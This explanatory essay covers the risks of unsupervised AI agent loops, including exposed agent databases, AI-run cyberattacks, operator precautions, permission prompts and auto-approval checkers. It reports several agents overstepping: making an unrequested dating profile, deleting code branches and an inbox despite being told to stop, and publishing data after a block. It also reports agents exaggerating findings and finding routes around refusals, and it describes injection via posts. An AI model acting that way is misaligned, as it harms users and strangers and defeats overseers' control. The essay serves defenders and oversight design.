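In late January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and let AI write its code. The security company Wiz soon found that anyone on the internet could read and change everything in Moltbook's database. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* describes the review that found this as simple and non-intrusive.

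Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that Moltbook's database exposed 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Anyone with one of these tokens could post as the agent it belonged to. Neowin's *Moltbook had an exposed database with over 20,000 emails* adds that 4,060 private conversations were readable, and that some contained keys to OpenAI accounts. Wiz could still edit posts after Moltbook's first attempted fix.

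Edited posts are more dangerous to agents than to people, because an attacker could have put a hostile instruction in a single post for thousands of agents to read. Wiz proved that this was possible, but that is not evidence that anyone did it.

The database also damaged Moltbook's reputation as a place where agents socialize on their own, because it showed that about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 agents each. Gal Nagli of Wiz wrote that the site could not tell an agent from a person with a script, and called it "largely humans operating fleets of bots" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Strange posts on Moltbook are therefore poor evidence of what models do without a task. Szeider's small experiments are better evidence because Szeider knew what instructions the agents had received.

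### A dating profile nobody asked for

An agent can also cause trouble without any attacker. In February 2026, the news agency AFP reported that Jack Luo, a computer science student, had told an OpenClaw agent to explore its abilities and connect to platforms for agents, such as Moltbook. Luo later found that it had made a profile for him on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site where agents act for their owners, and was screening possible partners. He had not asked for this, and said the profile did not reflect him authentically.

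It is debatable whether the agent exceeded its permissions. MoltMatch is a platform for agents, so joining it fits the literal instruction, and an agent told only to explore has to pick something. But most people would expect an assistant to ask before looking for a partner for them. The case rests on Luo's own account. It caused little damage, but it affected other people, who may have thought Luo was interested in them. AFP also found that at least one prominent profile on the site used photos of a Malaysian model without her consent.

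### Security after version 2.0

The OpenClaw Foundation, which now looks after the project, released version 2.0 on 30 August 2026. This version is easier to install and lets several people share a session with an agent. The Register's review, *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), criticized its security. The sandbox for untrusted code is off by default, and OpenClaw stores passwords and access keys unencrypted. Shared sessions have some controls but no file-level or network-level barriers.

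The sandbox is probably off by default because a confined agent can't reach many of the files and programs its owner wants it to use. But the default matters more as installation gets easier, because more new owners won't know the sandbox exists. For organizations that want stricter limits, VentureBeat pointed to NanoClaw, a smaller alternative that isolates agents in containers by design. The scans of reachable panels all predate version 2.0, so they can't show whether that version's owners are more careful.

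### The espionage campaign of 2025

Attackers can exploit other people's loops, and they can also run their own. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The company was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. A few of the attempts succeeded.

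Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The attackers chose the targets and approved the major steps, such as moving from exploring a system to breaking into it, so they were approvers in Feng and colleagues' terms. Between approvals, the agent sent thousands of requests, at times several per second. Nobody could have checked each one, so most of the agent's actions were unsupervised.

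If people do only 10 to 20% of the work, the same staff can run five to ten times as many campaigns, provided that the agents' work takes none of their time. In practice, the attackers had to spend time checking Claude's results, because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work. Anthropic saw these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic had an unusually good view of the campaign because the requests went through its own systems. Some outside security researchers complained that the report left out the technical traces they would need to check it or to look for the same attackers elsewhere. The company also argued that defenders should use AI, and it has a commercial interest in that argument because it sells AI.

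In other cases, people delegated less to the AI. The DFIR Report's *Bissa scanner exposed AI assisted mass exploitation and credential harvesting* (2026) traces a large AI-assisted operation to a single operator. The operation collected payroll and other business records. The case is good evidence of how much one person can do with AI tools, but it doesn't show that the agents could have run the operation without that person.

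### The rise since September 2026

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The attackers use what the NCSC calls "agentic offensive frameworks", harnesses originally meant for testing an organization's defenses with its permission. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that some victims suffered only outages, while others had their systems compromised.

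The timing of the rise is a little puzzling. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were repairing flaws at record rates but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported much the same on 3 November. The rise may have come late in the autumn, or victims may have taken weeks to report it. Attackers who used to work by hand may also have switched to agents, in which case AI-assisted attacks could rise sharply while the total barely changed. The news reports give no NCSC counts that would settle this.

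Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about eight times the earlier daily rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but this is an impression rather than a count. Breach reports can also come in clusters, because an intrusion at one supplier may lead many of its customers to report.

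On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of "largely automated" attacks on government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world since at least October. "Super intelligence" here means artificial intelligence. An executive order requires the term, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026), so it does not indicate how capable the attackers' models are. The FBI named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests.

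The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency went a little further, saying it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving such frameworks. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) points out that the agency didn't separate attempts from successful break-ins. The same article describes how hard it is to withdraw a tool once it is public. ARTEX, the framework that most concerns the FBI, came out in July and disappeared from GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse. By late November, a count found 8,427 ARTEX control pages on the internet, 90% of which had first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so the count doesn't measure the number of attackers.

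### How much the attackers' agents do alone

The clearest example of delegation comes from Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, whom Johnson quotes. An attacker asked a model to find a way into a healthcare organization in Argentina, without telling it how. After 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a weakness. By Loui's account, nobody directed its steps, so it ran in an unsupervised loop for at least that long. This is only one case, and Loui described only how the attack began.

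Other reports are better evidence of scale than of autonomy. Microsoft found that agents belonging to a group it links to the Chinese state had tried to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 customers, according to The Hacker News. In several attacks, the group obtained high-level access in under three hours. Ordinary scripts have made mass sign-in attempts for decades, so the scale shows only that people did not approve every attempt, not that an agent made them. Adaptation is a better sign of an agent, and the FBI looks for failed requests that are retried almost immediately with changes. Investigators must still infer that an agent was involved from traces, which attackers can alter.

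*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports the NCSC's remark that some intrusions gave attackers a foothold for further activity by agents or people, without specifying which. In the campaigns documented so far, according to The Hacker News, people still chose the targets and oversaw the runs. "Autonomous" in these headlines therefore refers to carrying out the steps. None of these sources documents an agent that decided on its own to attack for money or secrets, although models did accidentally reach real companies' systems in the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic.

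Breaking into computers suits a loop for much the same reason that porting software does: success is easy to check. Trying a stolen password shows whether it works, so the false reports that slowed the attackers in 2025 are easy to filter out. Attackers can also tolerate more failures than a legitimate business could, because the consequences fall mostly on the victims. In an October campaign that CrowdStrike described, a group targeted more than 200 organizations and planted malicious software at nine, fewer than 5%.

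### Old weaknesses, found faster

The NCSC believes agents have made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that none of the weaknesses involved were novel and that attackers already had everything the agents' tools gave them. The agency believes established good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

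Attacks can rise sharply even if each one is preventable, because good practice is hard to maintain everywhere. If an organization has 1,000 systems connected to the internet and each has a 99.9% chance of being properly secured, there is a 63% chance that at least one isn't. A human attacker might never find that system, but an agent can check them all with little effort. It is also easier to call an attack preventable afterwards, when everyone knows which system was insecure.

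The NCSC adds that current frameworks are noisy and so easy to detect, though later ones may not be. This helps defenders but distorts the statistics. If agents carried out 100 attacks and people 300, and defenders noticed 80% of the agents' attacks but 20% of people's attacks, agents would account for 57% of known attacks and 25% of real ones. The record would also omit quiet attacks by agents and attacks that victims notice but never report.

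Much of the remaining evidence comes from security companies, including Koi, Wiz, SecurityScorecard and CrowdStrike, which gain customers when people worry about agents. This is more of a reason to doubt their alarming language than their measurements, because they have data that nobody else has and Moltbook's database really was open. The industry is also divided about how bad the autumn was. In *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, Kobie (2026) reports that some firms are struggling to keep up with a rise in attacks that they blame on AI, while others disagree. Government agencies have nothing to sell, but they want organizations to act on their advice.

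The view that agents bring nothing new may not last. The autumn's attackers often relied on cheap open models, and Loui described some of those models as old. On 1 December, a week after its report on the rise, the NCSC called new results from the AI Security Institute "a significant step up in cyber capability". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had solved the institute's hardest hacking test, in which they had to find a way in that the designers had not planted. Good practice offers less protection against weaknesses that nobody knows about.

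## What operators are warned against and what they are advised to do

AutoGPT's developers write in its user guide that continuous mode, which has let the program loop unattended since 2023, is "NOT recommended" because it may make the AI run forever or take actions its user would not usually authorize. They also provide a setting that ends the loop after a chosen number of runs, but it does not prevent unauthorized actions during those runs.

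Coding agents now come with more specific warnings. As of November 2026, Anthropic tells people to use Claude Code's bypass mode only in isolated environments, because the mode "offers no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions". The first time a user starts an interactive session with the mode enabled, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for actions taken without checks. Claude Code stores the answer, so later sessions normally skip the dialog.

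As of May 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* labels the Codex setting that removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts "not recommended". But OpenAI directs users to that setting when they run Codex in a container where its own sandbox can't work.

The advice has changed since 2023. AutoGPT's developers advised against the mode itself, while Anthropic and OpenAI mainly advise against using it on a computer that matters. The advice about auto mode has loosened too. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, still recommended isolated environments. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. By default, auto mode stops Claude from starting another agent loop that has neither human approval nor a sandbox, although a user can start one.

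OpenClaw's best-known warning came from a maintainer called Shadow in January 2026. Shadow wrote that for anyone who can't understand how to run a command line, it is "far too dangerous of a project for you to use safely". That is sensible, but command-line skill is only a minimum, since the developer who lost 48,000 files to Claude Code had it.

### Government advice

In March 2026, China moved to restrict the use of OpenClaw in state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, citing unauthorized deletions, data leaks and excessive energy use. Meanwhile, local governments in several Chinese technology centers were announcing support for businesses built around the program.

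Cyber agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) on 1 May 2026, according to CISA (2026), one of the agencies involved. They advise organizations never to give agents "broad or unrestricted access" and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since dropping the task may be safer.

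According to Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, the agencies advise operators to begin with low-risk work and expand autonomy only as security controls mature. ASIS International's *Agentic AI safety guidance* quotes the agencies' closing advice to put "resilience, reversibility, and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. New Business carries the UK's own summary of the advice, which is to start small and plan for failure.

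The limit to non-sensitive tasks, taken literally, would rule out much of what companies already do with agents, since a company's source code is often sensitive. The agencies wrote mainly for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, which have more to lose than a hobbyist. They base much of their case on expert judgment and invented scenarios. In one scenario, an insider asks an agent that installs software updates to also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it.

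In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to a news report about an AI assistant that had changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo it. The agency recommended that a person review, approve and monitor agents' actions, especially when those actions could affect other people.

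### The reasons and the evidence for them

| Reason for the warning | Main evidence | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway cost | Arithmetic and a few reported bills | It can easily happen, but how often is unknown |
| Irreversible mistakes | Hundreds of user reports and a few well-documented losses | It does happen, but nobody has measured a rate |
| Hijacking | Controlled attacks by several research groups | The weakness is real, but there are few confirmed victims among ordinary operators |
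| Data leakage | Tests with working email accounts, exposed databases and company incident logs | It is a serious risk wherever an agent can read private data |
| Unclear responsibility | Legal reasoning and a few disputes | The question is open, but there is little evidence of how courts will answer it |

Irreversible mistakes are the best-documented cause of actual harm. Users have complained about them, and Anthropic, which has no reason to exaggerate them, has reported its own. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases from the company's internal log in which an agent deleted remote branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database.

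By contrast, hijacking has succeeded in many tests, but there are few public cases of harm. Attackers may rarely try it, or victims may not notice. Cost is the least worrying of the five because a fixed limit nearly eliminates the risk.

### Precautions for an overnight run

Suppose the owner of a small online shop wants an agent to move the shop's code to a new version of its payment software between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. The agent needs the code, the tests, a database of made-up customers and the new software, but not the live database, real customer records or the owner's email.

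**An isolated machine.** The owner rents a virtual machine, copies the code onto it and deletes the machine afterwards. A bad clean-up script would then destroy only a copy. The main drawback is upkeep. Anthropic notes that each new capability needs configuring and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. OpenAI warns that a malicious project can still steal anything in the container, including the login details for Codex. According to Anthropic's *Sandbox environments*, the files the agent reads also go to the company that runs the model.

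By default, Claude Code's built-in sandbox lets the agent retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox, and in bypass mode the retry needs no approval. Operators who rely on this sandbox should check that Anthropic's strict mode, which turns these retries off, is enabled.

**Narrow, short-lived credentials.** The owner creates a token that can only save changes to one branch of one project and expires at 8 a.m. PocketOS's agent could not have deleted the database with a token like this. If the token is stolen, the thief has at most nine hours to use it, compared with up to 30 days for a token that lasts that long. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex goes further by using stored secrets to set up the environment, then removing them before the agent starts.

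Narrow permissions can also make a job fail. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compares two models that decide which permissions a task needs. One withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks and the other, Claude Haiku, in 11%. Nobody is available to grant a missing permission overnight, so it is worth testing the token on a short run first. Even with a narrow token, the agent can still damage the one branch it is allowed to change.

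**Limits on network access.** Codex's sandbox blocks the network by default, but an operator can allow particular sites. The shop's agent would need access to the site that supplies the payment software, the site that hosts the code and the model provider. Blocking other sites makes it harder to send data to a stranger and keeps most hostile web pages away from the agent, but it also prevents the agent from looking up an obscure error. As a compromise, OpenAI offers a search tool that reads stored copies of pages instead of live ones.

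Data can still leak through an approved site. In one incident inside Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt, but a network rule that allowed all traffic to that site would have let it through.

**Spending and iteration caps.** A $100 spending cap leaves some room for an eight-hour run, which costs $84 at the hackathon team's rate of $10.50 an hour. Either kind of cap may stop a run that was about to succeed, and neither prevents a disaster early in the run, like the PocketOS deletion.

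Auto mode's blocks are a poor substitute for a cap because a run can continue after them. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code normally goes back to asking the user. If a non-interactive run has no way to ask, Claude Code refuses the action and keeps working.

**Backups the agent cannot reach.** The agent already can't reach the owner's original code, but anything it can change needs a copy in an account whose password is not on the machine. PocketOS's regular backups were on the volume that its agent deleted. Codex makes a project's version history read-only inside its sandbox, which protects saved versions but not unsaved work. Backups take up storage and need an occasional test to confirm that they can be restored, and they can't undo a leak or a payment.

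Operators can require approval only for irreversible actions. For example, an agent can edit and test an online shop's code all night, but the owner must approve the new code before it goes live. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. Software then blocks the most harmful actions, allows the harmless ones and sends the rest to a person. Broad categories lead the software to block safe actions, while very narrow ones take a lot of work to maintain. An action can also end up in the wrong category, such as when a command that seems to delete a test copy deletes the original.

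If Claude Code recognizes a command that would delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory, it asks for approval in the terminal and refuses the command if no one answers within two minutes.

Anthropic recommends that owners set a deny rule, enforced by software, for any limit that must hold. The auto-mode classifier also applies boundaries stated in conversation, such as "don't push", but it rereads the conversation each time, so a boundary can be lost if compaction removes the message.

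A log lets the owner reconstruct what happened, provided that someone reads it and the agent can't erase it, so it should be kept on a different machine from the agent. A log doesn't prevent harm by itself. It can also mislead, because if an attacker hijacks a trusted agent, the attacker's actions look like the agent's own.

A stop button should work without the agent's cooperation. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and did not stop when told to. Shutting down the virtual machine and canceling the token would work better than sending the agent a message, although the owner has to be awake to do either.

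These precautions limit the damage the agent can do overnight. They don't include a check of its code, so the owner could still approve a faulty payment system in the morning.

### Do permission prompts protect anyone?

One argument against constant approval prompts is that Claude Code users approve nearly all of them. In Anthropic's study, most testers approved even a plainly dangerous command. Users also switch the prompts off. As of June 2026, 5% of Anthropic's active command-line users had a rule allowing any command, and another 43% had rules broad enough to have the same effect.

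Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than others, perhaps because they used agents more. The sample doesn't represent all developers, but the result makes sense because code stays on the screen for review, while a command's effects may never appear in that code.

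Some approval prompts give users too little information to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Automatic approval by the user played a part in 80 of them, and prompts with too little detail played a part in 31. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

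*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that attention is limited, so a system that asks 500 questions a day may be less safe than one that asks five. In Anthropic's study, testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% to about 5% over a session. By a rough calculation, a filter that reduced the prompts enough to keep the rate at 17% could show people only 30% of the dangerous commands, and they would still stop about as many as the tired reviewers did.

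Yan's experiment supports this argument less strongly. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

| Arrangement | Average prompts | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about every action | 18 | 40% |
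| A model allowed some actions and asked about the rest | 10 | 46% |
| Participants' own rules decided, or asked | 10.9 | 67% |

Fewer prompts did not make people more careful. Participants who wrote their own rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" 81% of the time, which mostly postponed the decision. The result in the third row is the least certain, because Yan added participants to that group after random assignment had ended. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to tire anyone.

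Approving an unrequested action was not always a mistake. For example, most participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would want. People who answered every prompt blocked about 60% of the unrequested actions, while Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, which may explain part of the difference.

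### Automatic approval

Automatic checkers don't get tired, and they save time. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as it did under the old default. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, so the comparison doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference.

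Anthropic's early version of the classifier missed 17% of real cases in which an agent went too far. There were only 52 such cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history.

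The best independent test found much worse results. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran three products on 128 routine jobs, such as restarting services and deleting old files. They recorded each action the agents proposed and whether the product's checker approved it. They then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could touch, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

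| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked | Out-of-scope actions approved after the scope was stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 8% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 20% |

With the original requests, the checkers barely distinguished out-of-scope actions from permitted ones. Codex's checker blocked a slightly larger share of the permitted ones.

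This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands. Those commands were obviously dangerous, while most of the actions in Yang and colleagues' test were wrong only because they broke a rule the checker hadn't been given. For example, if a user asks an agent to delete old test files, the checker can't know that some belong to a colleague and must stay. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the relevant rule appeared in neither the request nor the output of the agent's tools.

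Replacing Claude Code's checker with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not solve this. Missed actions fell from 10 to 1, but only because the model refused to judge the difficult cases and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In a separate set of 224 permitted actions, Claude Code blocked 134, up from 23.

Stating the scope also changed what the agents tried to do. When the researchers repeated all 128 jobs with the extra sentence, none of the 384 runs included an out-of-scope action. The researchers took the sentences from the same rules they used for grading, so a sentence written by an ordinary operator would leave gaps. Adding one is still the easiest precaution available. The shop's owner could write that the agent may change only the payment code and use only the test database.

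The argument for keeping a person in the decision is that people know things nobody has written down, such as who owns a particular file. Anthropic warns that its own auto mode does not replace careful human review on high-stakes systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes forms of oversight in which people make fewer but better decisions, such as reviewing a plan before the agent carries it out and marking irreversible actions. Claude Code users already reject plans far more often than individual requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) proposes that prompts also show whether an action can be undone.

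Refusing an agent's request may not prevent the result the operator wants to avoid, since agents look for another way to finish the task after a refusal. An operator who wants to rule out a result, not just one command, needs to limit what the agent can access.

The evidence therefore supports dropping most routine approval prompts, at least inside a sandbox, but not leaving people out of the few decisions that could do lasting harm.

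### Who answers for an agent's acts

An agent is not a legal person and can't be sued, so responsibility has to fall on its operator, its developer or someone else involved. In a 2024 British Columbia case, a customer had relied on wrong fare information from Air Canada's website chatbot. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. The ruling was on a small claim about a chatbot and doesn't bind other courts, but they would probably also reject an operator's attempt to blame an agent.

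Responsibility is harder to assign in the gym case, where the user asked only for a booking and the assistant removed a stranger from the waiting list. The stranger might blame the user, the assistant's developer or the gym, whose system allowed the change. Claude Code's dialog shows where Anthropic would like responsibility to lie, but an agreement between a user and a developer doesn't bind the stranger.

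The European Union's AI Act has specific rules on human oversight only for "high-risk" systems, a category that depends mostly on what a system is for. An overnight coding run would normally not be high-risk, but an agent that selects job applicants probably would be. Andon Labs' agent in Stockholm, for example, hired staff.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, override it, and halt it with a stop button or similar control. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not generally require a person to approve every action, so an unsupervised loop could in principle comply.

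These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Once they apply, having a person who approves nearly every request without reading it would be weak evidence of effective oversight.
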